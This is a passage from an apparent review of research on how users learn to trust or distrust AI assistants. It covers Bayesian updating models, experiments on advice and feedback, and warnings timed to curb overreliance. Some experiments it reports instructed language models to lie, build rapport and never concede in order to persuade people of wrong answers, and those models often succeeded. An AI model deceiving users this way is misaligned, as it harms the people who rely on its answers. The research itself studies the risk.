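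Some users may hardly react to isolated errors but check the next answer after two errors in a row, then go back to accepting answers if that one is right. The Beta-binomial model would predict too little checking by these users right after a cluster of errors and perhaps too much later on. Researchers can look for such users by comparing people who saw errors in clusters with people who saw the same number spread out.

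The same person can show both conservatism and recency (giving the latest outcome too much weight), though the two seem to conflict. Suppose Ana always moves her belief 5% of the way toward the latest outcome. A rational updater with a prior strength of 10 moves 9% of the way on the first trial, 5% on the tenth and less than 1% on the hundredth. Ana will therefore look conservative in an experiment with ten trials, but will seem to overreact to recent events in one with 160. The delegation experiment had ten trials per task and the ship experiments had at least 120, so participants in both may have been learning in the same way.

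Other studies suggest that early experience has a lasting effect. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes earlier work by the same research group in which good and bad first impressions of an intelligent system affected how much people relied on it. This may be because people pay less attention to feedback after the first few answers, which would fit the small decline in how often reports changed in the delegation experiment.

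Suppose two users start with a Beta(7, 3) prior on an assistant's accuracy and both see it get eight out of ten answers right, but each stops updating after three answers. If the first user's three are all right, that user's estimate will settle at 77%. If the second user's three include both errors, the estimate will settle at 62%. A rational updater would use all ten answers and reach 75% in either order. The first user is the one at risk of overreliance, because that user's estimate stays high when the errors arrive.

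When an assistant does well at first and then gets worse, a user who is still guided by her first impression will accept many of the new errors, while one who follows recent outcomes will soon start checking. The delegation experiment doesn't show which response is more common, because its errors came at random places and the researchers did not compare groups who saw the same outcomes in different orders.

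### Strong reactions to visible errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's mistakes. In its experiments, people who had seen a statistical algorithm make forecasts often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who had made the same mistake. The finding concerns people who have seen an algorithm err, so it doesn't imply that people dislike algorithms from the start.

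Losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human can be rational. Suppose someone expects an algorithm to be right 95% of the time and a human 75% of the time, both with a prior strength of 10. One error from each lowers her estimate for the algorithm by 8.6 percentage points and her estimate for the human by 6.8, because the algorithm's error surprised her more. But she should still prefer the algorithm, which she now expects to be right 86% of the time, compared with 68% for the human. Choosing the human after seeing the algorithm outperform them is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule, unless she cares about something other than accuracy.

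Aversion and conservatism could both be real if aversion affects choices and conservatism affects beliefs. Dietvorst and colleagues observed which forecaster people chose, while the slope of 0.5 describes reported beliefs. A user might lower her estimate of the assistant by only 3 points after an error and still stop using it, because she would feel foolish if it failed again. A modeler would represent this by changing the decision rule and keeping the updating rule, and could test for it by comparing people who report the same belief, some of whom have just seen an error. If those who have just seen an error rely on the assistant less, belief alone doesn't fully explain their reaction.

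People may react more mildly to errors from generative AI. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, average bids to use the tool were 6 cents lower after five errors in ten attempts than after one. A rational updater with a Beta(7, 3) prior would expect the tool to succeed 80% of the time after one error and 60% after five. At $0.50 per success, that should lower the tool's value by 10 cents. The smaller drop looks more like conservatism than aversion, although this comparison depends on the assumed prior and on people bidding what they think the tool is worth.

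Simple comparisons can also exaggerate the effect of an AI's mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI contradicted something they were nearly certain about and they hardly changed their minds. The researchers treated this as a sign that the person thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, people changed their beliefs in response to the AI's recommendation 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But the people in this situation tended to be those who rarely change their minds. After adjusting for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the researchers found that the 11-point gap shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer significant. The experiment measured people's beliefs about the task, not their beliefs about the AI's accuracy, but the same problem would affect any forecaster who compares users who have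 caught an error with users who haven't.

Aversion reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, and it starts only after people notice an error. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on a language model tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence that the model was inaccurate. If Ana abandons an assistant after catching one wrong visa date, she avoids all its later errors but also misses its correct answers. Aversion protects her least from an assistant whose mistakes are hard to notice, because she can't react to a wrong date she never discovers.

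## Repeated wrong advice, with and without feedback

Participants in the delegation experiment saw the correct answers, but ordinary users often can only compare the assistant's answer with their own opinion. If the assistant contradicts something Ana is sure of, that is still some evidence that it is unreliable. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. In November 2026, Jones and colleagues published four experiments on whether people learn from such disagreements.

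### Learning about a source without seeing the answers

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of judging a source. In outcome-based updating, the user checks the source's past answers against what turned out to be true, as the Beta-binomial model assumes. In expectation-based updating, she judges the source by how well its answers fit what she already believes.

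Take a yes-or-no question on which Ana's self-confidence is s, and an assistant with accuracy θ whose errors are independent of hers. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so

$$P(\text{disagree}\mid\theta) = \theta(1-s) + (1-\theta)s$$

Suppose Ana wants to know whether the assistant is right 90% of the time or only 50%. If she is 60% sure of her own answer, she will disagree with the good assistant 42% of the time and with the bad one 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a disagreement, which is the first probability divided by the second, is 0.84. If she is 95% sure, the probabilities are 14% and 50%, and the ratio is 0.28, which is further from 1, so she learns more about the assistant from a disagreement.

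The table shows how one answer changes her accuracy belief if she starts with even odds on the two possibilities, and so at 70%.

| Ana's self-confidence | Ratio for a disagreement | Belief after a disagreement | Belief after an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 68% | 71% |
| 80% | 0.52 | 64% | 74% |
| 95% | 0.28 | 59% | 75% |
| She learns the correct answer | 0.20 (wrong answer) | 57% (wrong answer) | 76% (right answer) |

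When Ana is 95% confident in her own answer, she learns nearly as much from a disagreement with the assistant as from being told that it was wrong. At 60%, she would need about seven disagreements to learn as much as from one at 95%, and when she is only guessing, she learns nothing from a disagreement. She therefore learns most from the assistant's errors on questions where she hardly needs its help. If she mostly asks about things she doesn't know, she could use a bad assistant for months without getting much evidence against it.

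These ratios also assume that her confidence is justified. If she feels 95% sure but is right only 55% of the time, the correct ratio for a disagreement is 0.92. If she uses 0.28 instead, she will blame the assistant for many of her own mistakes.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines two Bayesian models of this kind of learning. In the model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Erik Olsson's model allows any accuracy from always right to always wrong, and weights each possible accuracy by the probability of agreement or disagreement described above. In both models, a report changes beliefs about the claim and the source at once.

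When a user updates both her belief in a claim and her trust in its source, repeated wrong answers can make her trust the source more. Suppose she has no opinion on a claim and expects the source to be right two thirds of the time, but it always gives the wrong answer. In Olsson's model, the first false report makes her 67% sure of the falsehood. The second report matches what she now believes, so it raises her confidence in the falsehood to 80% and her trust in the source from 67% to 70%.

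Merdes and colleagues simulated users who received ten reports on one claim. In both models, users who began by mildly trusting a systematically wrong source failed to discover that it was wrong. A user who never changed her trust ended up with about equally accurate beliefs. Knowing beforehand how often such claims were true improved users' estimates of the source, but mainly when the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, so users already knew most of the answer. Ana asks about many different things, so she is less likely to miss that the assistant is systematically wrong, but she could if she accepts a wrong answer and then remembers it as something the assistant got right.

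Experiments show that people do judge advisers by agreement. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) asked people which of two boxes held more dots and gave them advice from four simulated advisers. The first experiment had 46 participants, and the advisers' errors were independent of theirs. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, even on participants who received no feedback after each trial.

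A second experiment, also with 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. Accuracy had only a small effect on how much the advisers influenced participants' decisions. In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. Without feedback, participants most trusted the adviser who tended to agree with them when they felt sure. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar pattern with machine-learning models. When people had no information about a model's performance, its agreement with them on cases where they felt confident affected how much they relied on it. This effect changed once they learned how well the model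 did overall.

Agreement is a poor way to judge an assistant when the user and the assistant share misconceptions. If Ana confidently believes a popular myth about foreign driving licences and the assistant repeats it, she will take the agreement as strong evidence that the assistant is good.

### Four experiments with a persuasive assistant

Jones and colleagues tested how people learn about an assistant through conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock into the water from a canoe floating in the pool. The correct answer is that it falls. Participants in the first experiment got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

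Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was a language model in most conditions. They could talk for up to five minutes per question, but in the first experiment the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. After each conversation, they answered the question again. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth was used to measure that record's effect.

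The researchers assigned the model an answer to argue for in each conversation. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the first two experiments, these four conversations covered the participant's two most confident correct answers and two most confident incorrect answers. Helpful and unhelpful advisers therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, but on opposite questions. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

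The experiments differed in several ways:

- **Experiment 1** had 123 students and used GPT-4.5. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer. The fifth question was one they were unsure about.
- **Experiment 2** repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback.
- **Experiment 3** randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a one-line hint that stated an answer without any argument. It dropped the mixed adviser. The fifth question was the one participants had most confidently answered correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.
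- **Experiment 4** recruited adults online and gave all of them feedback. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The analysis covered 263 people who received advice, and they were confident about the fifth question.

The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | After a helpful record | After a mixed record | After an unhelpful record |
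|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, a language model's record strongly affected how often participants switched to its answers. Without feedback, they switched about as often to the answers of an assistant that had always been wrong as to those of one that had always been right. In Experiment 3, they switched more often to the answers of the assistant that had always been wrong, but the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

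Experiment 3 provides the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. It also measures overreliance directly, since every switch in the fifth conversation was from a right answer to a wrong one. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

In Experiment 1, when a helpful adviser disagreed with participants, the share who switched to the adviser's answer rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. With an unhelpful adviser, the share fell from 56% to 35% over the same conversations, then rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because participants were unsure about that question.

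### Comparing the results with a Bayesian forecast

Jones and colleagues did not fit an updating model to their data. The forecasts below are illustrative calculations from their published averages, using the Beta(7, 3) prior and logistic decision rule from earlier sections.

Without feedback, a participant who judges the adviser only by whether it shares her original opinions sees two agreements and two disagreements, whatever the adviser's record. In Experiment 2, her estimate of the adviser's accuracy would end at about 65% in every condition, while her confidence in her own answer to the fifth question would be about 61.5%. She would therefore switch to the adviser's answer after any of the three records. The observed rates of 90%, 88% and 89% fit this prediction, so they don't show that participants failed to learn something a rational updater would have learned from agreement.

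Conversation could have given participants more to learn from. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched to a helpful adviser's answer 83% of the time and to an unhelpful one's 53% of the time. A participant who counted every answer she accepted as a success would end up about 76% confident in the helpful adviser and 72% confident in the unhelpful one. The experiment was too small to detect the effect of this 4-point difference, because the 95% margin of error on the gap between the helpful and unhelpful groups was about 13 points in either direction.

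The result also doesn't contradict Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people can learn without feedback. Their participants were right about 71% of the time and saw each adviser 100 times. At that accuracy, they would agree on about 62% of trials with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and on about 54% with one who is right 60% of the time. A person could notice this difference over hundreds of trials, but not over four conversations. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants were also wrong on 45% of the answers they were at least 90% confident about, so an adviser's agreement with those answers was weak evidence of the adviser's accuracy.

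The forecast is less accurate with feedback. In Experiment 1, participants rated their confidence in their original answer to the fifth question at 21% on average, on a scale where 0% meant completely unsure. Since a guess between two options is right half the time, this corresponds to a self-confidence of about 60.5%, though some participants may have used the scale differently. Four errors lower a Beta(7, 3) belief about the AI's accuracy from 70% to 50%. Someone who compares this belief with her self-confidence should therefore keep her own answer, but 61% of participants switched.

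Guessing could account for part of the 61%. Jones and colleagues calculate that participants who ignored the adviser and changed their answers based on their own uncertainty would have ended up with the adviser's answer about 40% of the time. The observed rate was significantly higher.

A stronger prior also changes the forecast. With a strength of 40, four errors lower the belief only to 64%, so the simple comparison predicts a switch, as it does for any strength above about 26. With the original prior, updating at half speed, as participants did on average in the delegation experiment, does not change the forecast, because the belief still falls to 58%.

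The next table adds the logistic rule with a sharpness of 10, the value from the earlier simulation.

| Record with feedback | Belief, strength 10 | Predicted switching | Belief, strength 40 | Predicted switching | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right | 79% | 86% | 73% | 77% | 95% |
| Two right, two wrong | 64% | 59% | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Four wrong | 50% | 26% | 64% | 58% | 61% |

With the weak prior, the forecast after four errors is 35 points too low. The strong prior comes close in that case but predicts a difference of only 19 points between a good record and a bad one, when the actual difference was 34. The gap between the conditions suggests that participants reacted strongly to the adviser's record, although they might seem stubborn from the unhelpful condition alone.

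Both versions also predict too little switching after every record. One remedy is to keep the prior strength of 10 and add 14 points to the adviser's side of the comparison, as if it were that much more accurate than its record implies. The predictions become 96%, 86% and 59%, close to the observed rates, as expected given that the 14 points come from the same three results. The other experiments provide a better test. In Experiment 2, the same adjustment predicts 85% switching, close to the observed 88% to 90%, but the fifth question was again one that participants were unsure about.

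The forecast may also explain why reliance on language models seemed to start high in these experiments and then fall more after errors than it rose after successes. If people already expect the assistant to be right, a record of helpful answers can't increase their reliance much.

### Why people gave up confident answers

Experiment 3 is a harder test because participants began the fifth conversation nearly certain of their answer. Their stated confidence of 95% corresponds to a self-confidence of 97.5%. With a Beta(7, 3) prior, four successes raise the believed accuracy of the adviser to only 79%, so nobody following the simple comparison should switch, but 67% of participants who received feedback did.

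They may have become less sure of themselves because the feedback showed that two of their four confident answers in the earlier conversations were wrong. A rational updater would then be less confident in her fifth answer. If her confidence in such answers also has the weight of ten past observations, it falls from 97.5% to 84%. If it has the weight of only four, it falls to 74%, below her belief in the helpful adviser. The effect would be smaller in Experiment 1, where the same feedback would lower self-confidence on the fifth question from 60.5% to about 58%.

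The table applies this idea to Experiment 3. The prior strength and sharpness are both still 10, and the 14 extra points estimated from Experiment 1 still apply only to conversations.

| Condition in Experiment 3 | Predicted, self-confidence unchanged | Predicted, self-confidence lowered by feedback | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback, four right | 38% | 70% | 67% |
| Conversation, feedback, four wrong | 3% | 12% | 21% |
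| Hint, feedback, four right | 13% | 37% | 25% |
| Hint, feedback, four wrong | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 14% | 14% | 38% (helpful), 48% (unhelpful) |
| Hint, no feedback | 4% | 4% | 19% (helpful), 16% (unhelpful) |

Accounting for self-doubt brings the forecasts for the feedback groups much closer to the results. The groups with helpful and unhelpful advisers both learned that half of their confident answers were wrong, so self-doubt alone can't explain the difference between them, which has to come from the adviser's record.

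The explanation doesn't work for participants who received no feedback. They had no official confirmation that any of their answers were wrong, but 38% to 48% of them gave up a correct answer they were almost certain about, compared with the 14% the model predicts. Perhaps the adviser created the self-doubt. In the early conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was correct and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who had just abandoned two confident answers might be less sure of a third, even if all three were right.

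People may also have been less certain than their ratings implied. If so, a forecaster who takes a rating of 95% literally would underestimate switching, though feedback about the person's past answers could correct the rating. Careless answers could also explain some of the switching among people who saw only a hint. The published averages are not enough to separate these explanations.

### What conversation adds to a track record

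A model that counts successes and failures predicts equal reliance on a hint and a conversation if both advisers have the same record. In Experiment 3, participants in the two groups also learned the same thing about their own accuracy. But after a helpful record with feedback, 67% switched following a conversation and only 25% following a hint. Self-doubt and trust in the adviser's record therefore don't fully explain why most people gave up a correct answer.

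Some of the gap may come from different starting beliefs. The hints came from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have sounded less competent to participants than an adviser they could question. Conversation also gives people arguments, which are additional evidence about the question in Bayesian terms. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a person thinks she is to hear the argument if the adviser's answer is true than if it is false.

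Someone who is 97.5% sure of her answer gives it odds of 39 to 1. If she thinks the adviser is right half of the time, its disagreement alone should not change those odds. She should switch only if she considers its argument more than 39 times as likely if its answer is true than if hers is. If she thinks the adviser is right 79% of the time, a ratio of about 11 is enough. For the participant in Experiment 1 who was 60.5% sure and had seen four errors, a ratio of just over 1.5 would be enough. This is one reason a bad record may fail to protect people who are unsure, since they may no longer trust the adviser but still find its explanation plausible.

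Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that a helpful record mattered more in conversation than with hints. A helpful record raised switching by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 with hints, but switching was much rarer with hints. By the raw percentages, it multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversation and five with hints, and the researchers' test of the difference was far from significant (p = 0.57). A forecaster could therefore reasonably start by treating the argument and the record as separate, additive influences in the logistic rule.

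The results for human advisers in Experiment 4 are hard to explain with this simple approach. These advisers had the same records of right and wrong answers as the language model, and participants saw the same feedback. Moving from a mixed to a helpful record raised switching by 35 percentage points for the model, from 55% to 90%, but by a nonsignificant 6 points for humans. Adding a constant to represent better arguments would make people rely more on the model throughout, but it wouldn't explain why a better record hardly increased switching for human advisers.

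The transcripts suggest a reason. Even when human advisers were arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The model's messages were also about four times as long and used mathematics much more often. An adviser can get a two-choice question right by luck, so a rational listener should give less credit for a right answer if the explanation is poor. The updating rule would need to count such an answer as less than one success. People may also expect software to behave more consistently than a person. Participants were not told whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to the language model correctly guessed that it was not.

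### When wrong answers are harder to accept than right ones

A model with one accuracy belief and one level of self-confidence predicts that users will accept right and wrong answers equally often. In Jones and colleagues' data, this roughly holds when participants were unsure. On the fifth question in Experiment 1, which was such a case, the adviser persuaded participants 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 76% when it argued for a right one. This difference was not significant, nor was there a significant difference in Experiment 2.

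The researchers pooled the first and fifth conversations from all four experiments. Language models were about equally persuasive for right and wrong answers when participants stated 50% confidence, but about 17 percentage points more persuasive for right answers when participants stated 90%. Most of this difference came from participants who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that the model would talk them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For participants who had started with the wrong answer, the estimated chance that the model would talk them into the right one fell only from 83% to 77%.

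Confident people who were right may have had knowledge they could use to find flaws in an argument. Hints gave them no argument to examine, and in the early trials of Experiment 3 without feedback, participants accepted false hints slightly more often than true ones (32% compared with 25%). A model that predicts acceptance of wrong answers therefore needs to account for whether the assistant has explained its answer and whether the user knows enough to judge the explanation. Asking users to rate their own expertise may not be enough to measure that knowledge, because people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate and more confident, but no better at resisting the adviser. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted the adviser more.

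Noticing an error did not necessarily make people more cautious later. In Experiments 2 and 3, participants without feedback often rejected false arguments in the early conversations, but this did not make them less likely to accept an unhelpful adviser's final answer. In Experiment 2, they also rated the unhelpful adviser afterwards as having been wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). The researchers suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

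### Deliberate falsehoods and ordinary errors

In these experiments, the researchers told the language models to build rapport with participants and persuade them of an assigned answer. They allowed the models to lie and told them never to change sides. They report that the models could usually have answered the questions correctly if asked normally. An assistant that makes an honest mistake, by contrast, may express doubt or correct itself when a user objects, which would make the error easier to reject.

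Even with their instructions, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer. Participants who had disagreed with the model adopted its assigned answer 8% of the time when it conceded and 71% of the time when it didn't. Half of the concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the false answer was especially hard to defend. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but the researchers had already removed the questions that caused most concessions.

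Ordinary errors could also be more persuasive than these. An assistant that is free to choose its answer will tend to choose one it can support, and people may find its mistakes plausible too. Jones and colleagues raise this possibility, and also point out that they paid nothing for correct answers, so people might be more careful when mistakes have consequences for them.

A rational user's expectations of an assistant should depend on why it made an error. If Ana thinks the assistant misread a date, she might trust it on her next question, but if she thinks someone instructed it to mislead her, she should expect more false answers. Participants in Experiment 1 who had seen an unhelpful adviser fail four times couldn't tell which explanation was right. On a seven-point scale, they gave honest error an average of 5.7 and deliberate deception 5.9. A Beta-binomial model doesn't distinguish them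 either, because each adds one failure to the count.

Four errors in a row are also very rare with a good assistant. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance is about 6 in a million. Errors concentrated in one subject would make such a run more likely, but most users' recent experience will look more like the helpful condition, in which a wrong answer follows a series of right ones. In Experiment 1, where participants had feedback and an adviser with a perfect record, 96% adopted a wrong answer when the adviser argued for it in the fifth conversation. This figure comes from only 24 people, all of whom were unsure about the question. The Beta forecast of 86% was closer here than in the unhelpful condition, because users who have seen four right answers have no warning that the fifth will be wrong.

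## Using a forecast to decide when to warn the user

After a run of right answers, a user has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, but a developer could remind her to check it. A forecast of reliance could help the developer time these reminders by predicting when the user would accept a wrong answer. This is useful when the developer doesn't know which answers are wrong, since otherwise the assistant could correct them.

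### What a warning is worth

Suppose the assistant is wrong with probability q, and a warning lowers Ana's chance of accepting a wrong answer by d and a right answer by e. Accepting a wrong answer costs her L, rejecting a right one costs R, and reading the warning costs C. The warning is worth showing when

$$q\,d\,L > C + (1-q)\,e\,R$$

Suppose Ana asks an assistant a visa question. She would lose 60 minutes if she accepted a wrong answer and spend 5 minutes searching if she rejected a right one. The assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and a 10-second warning makes her 20 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and 5 points less likely to accept a right one. On average, the warning saves her 36 seconds and takes up 24. If the assistant were wrong only 1% of the time, the warning would save her 7 seconds and take up 25.

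The forecast matters because d can't be larger than Ana's current chance of accepting a wrong answer. If she would catch 90% of errors without a warning, even a perfect warning could save her only 18 seconds. Her overall chance of accepting an answer equals this limit only if she accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

A warning also has to change what people do, and a standard one may not. In the chatbot study by Ding and colleagues, the software reminded participants to verify the output whenever its estimate of their trust exceeded its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness by too much. When the reminder appeared alone, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. The triggering gap was only 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the average error in Guo and Yang's forecasts of trust in drones. A system with errors that large would often warn the wrong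 people.

Telling users they can rely on the system is also risky. The software showed this message when it estimated that a participant's trust was too low. Its starting estimate of the chatbot's reliability, 0.925, came from a general-knowledge benchmark, so it classed every participant as too distrustful at the start of each session, regardless of how accurate the chatbot was on the legal or hiring task.

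### Warnings timed by reported trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested warnings that depend on how much the user trusts the assistant. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with its stated confidence, made a final decision and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

People with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-choice school science questions, and were right 67% of the time without help. Doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms, and were right 74% of the time without help. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. A second version, used only for the science questions, was right 64% of the time and overconfident. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

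The researchers looked only at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and defined overreliance as switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong. Doctors switched for 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers grouped all the cases by the last reported trust score and calculated how often people switched at each score. Across the three settings, trust correlated with switching at 0.80 to 0.95 and with overreliance at 0.50 to 0.78. The correlation between a person's trust and their next decision would be much lower. Suppose people report each score from 0 to 10 equally often, and their chance of switching rises steadily from 25% at 0 to 75% at 10. The scores then correlate perfectly with the switching rates,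 but only at 0.32 with individual decisions, because each decision is either a switch or not. Someone who predicted a switch whenever trust was above 5 would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Grouping also mixes differences between people with changes within a person. If Ana always reports 9 and usually switches, while Ben always reports 3 and rarely switches, the pooled data will show a strong relationship between what users report and whether they switch. A developer could use that relationship to decide which users to warn, but not when to warn them.

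Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what the AI did when the user's trust was low (4 or below) or high (9 or 10). At low trust it gave a short argument for its answer, and at high trust it gave a counter-explanation, which kept the same answer but offered one or two reasons it might be wrong. They also tried two delays that added no new information.

| Change to the AI | When participants saw it | Result at those moments |
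|---|---|---|
| Argument for its answer | Low trust | Underreliance fell by 13% to 31%, and final accuracy rose by 10% to 19% |
| Counter-explanation | High trust | Overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, and final accuracy rose by 8% to 20% |
| "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds | Low trust | Little or no benefit |
| Forced 10-second pause before deciding | High trust | Less inappropriate reliance and higher accuracy |

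A warning that only lowered Ana's belief in the assistant would make her reject more right answers too. Counter-explanations seem to have done better. The sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates fell by 19% to 36%, so in at least one setting people must also have rejected fewer right answers. One likely reason is that a counter-explanation is about the particular question, and reasons to doubt a right answer tend to be weaker than reasons to doubt a wrong one. The pause may have given people time to use what they knew, though it added no information.

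Showing counter-explanations on every question helped less. When trust was high, participants who always saw them did worse with the overconfident AI than participants who never saw them. Showing supporting arguments on every question made doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may stop examining explanations they see all the time.

The benefit may have come from matching the warnings to trust or just from making them rare. The study could not separate the two because it had no group that saw the same number of counter-explanations at random moments. In most conditions, fewer than ten people had at least three relevant cases at low or high trust, so a few participants could have had a large influence. Because a warning can change the trust people report afterwards, the high-trust cases in different groups also may not be comparable.

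A further test replaced the simulation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, for the science questions. The model worked through each question ten times and gave its most common answer. When the user's trust was high, it took its counter-explanation from an attempt that had reached the other answer. With 30 people in each group, overreliance at high trust was 42.4% with these changes and 56.4% without them, and underreliance at low trust was 44.4% with them and 65.1% without. The researchers report no significance test for these differences. The method also gives the user no counter-explanation when all ten attempts reach the same wrong answer.

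### Predicting trust without asking for it

All these interventions relied on participants reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether a system could estimate trust from the interaction history alone, as it would have to if users gave no ratings. They used 45 sessions to develop five estimation methods and 30 others to test them.

The table below gives each method's correlation with reported trust and its F1 score for detecting high and low trust. F1 combines the share of flagged moments that were correct with the share of true cases the method found, and a perfect score is 1. The method listed as "fixed learning rate" is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with trust on a scale from −1 to 1.

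| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Fixed learning rate | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fixed learning rate, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

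Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in trust. An F1 of 0.5 is also poor. If trust is high at 20 moments out of 100, a method with that score might flag 10 of them, miss the other 10, and raise 10 false alarms. If trust were high at a third of the moments, flagging every moment would also score 0.5.

Warnings help less when the forecast misses moments of high trust. In the language-model test, overreliance at high trust was 14 points lower with the interventions. If the forecast caught only half of those moments and the warning worked equally well on each, the reduction would be 7 points. False alarms would also make warnings more common, which seemed to weaken them.

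These results don't rule out a better model. The researchers did not test a Beta-binomial model or fit any method to individual users, and the fixed-rate methods start everyone at the same level of trust. Guo and Yang's forecasts used each person's early trust ratings and an occasional later one. Asking for ratings may do little harm, since in a separate comparison overreliance was 34.8% among people who reported their trust and 37.2% among people who did not. A developer could therefore occasionally ask Ana to rate her trust, if she is willing.

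### Warnings timed by behaviour

A developer could instead watch what users do with an answer. Liu and colleagues recorded mouse and keyboard activity from 77 people as they ranked survival items, summarized an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes per task. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to include plausible errors and defend them. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 60 to 70 per task. They split these into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar windows with a clustering algorithm, and compared the groups' overreliance scores.

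In trip planning, people in high-overreliance groups copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the result. People in low-overreliance groups pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. Reading the task carefully at the start was also associated with low overreliance. In the ranking task, people who switched to the assistant's answer before each choice tended to overrely more than people who read the answer once and then worked alone.

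One group of nine people with high overreliance paused, typed follow-up questions and then accepted the assistant's defence of its errors. A developer who treated follow-up questions as evidence of careful checking would not warn these users.

The patterns are a reasonable source of ideas for a forecast, but Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. Each person had one overreliance score per task, and every window from that task received the same score, so the thousands of overlapping windows come from only 60 to 70 people. The researchers also kept only groups whose scores were similar in the training and test data. This removes unstable patterns, but the test data can then no longer show how well the remaining patterns would work for new users. Time pressure could also have caused some of the copying.

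Someone who pastes everything will keep the errors along with the correct material, so frequent pasting may indicate high reliance on any answer, right or wrong. Pasting is more useful than a trust score in one respect, because it happens when the user accepts the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that an interface could respond by highlighting names and numbers in the pasted text and looking for supporting sources. Ana would then see the visa date marked for checking as she copied it into her plans.

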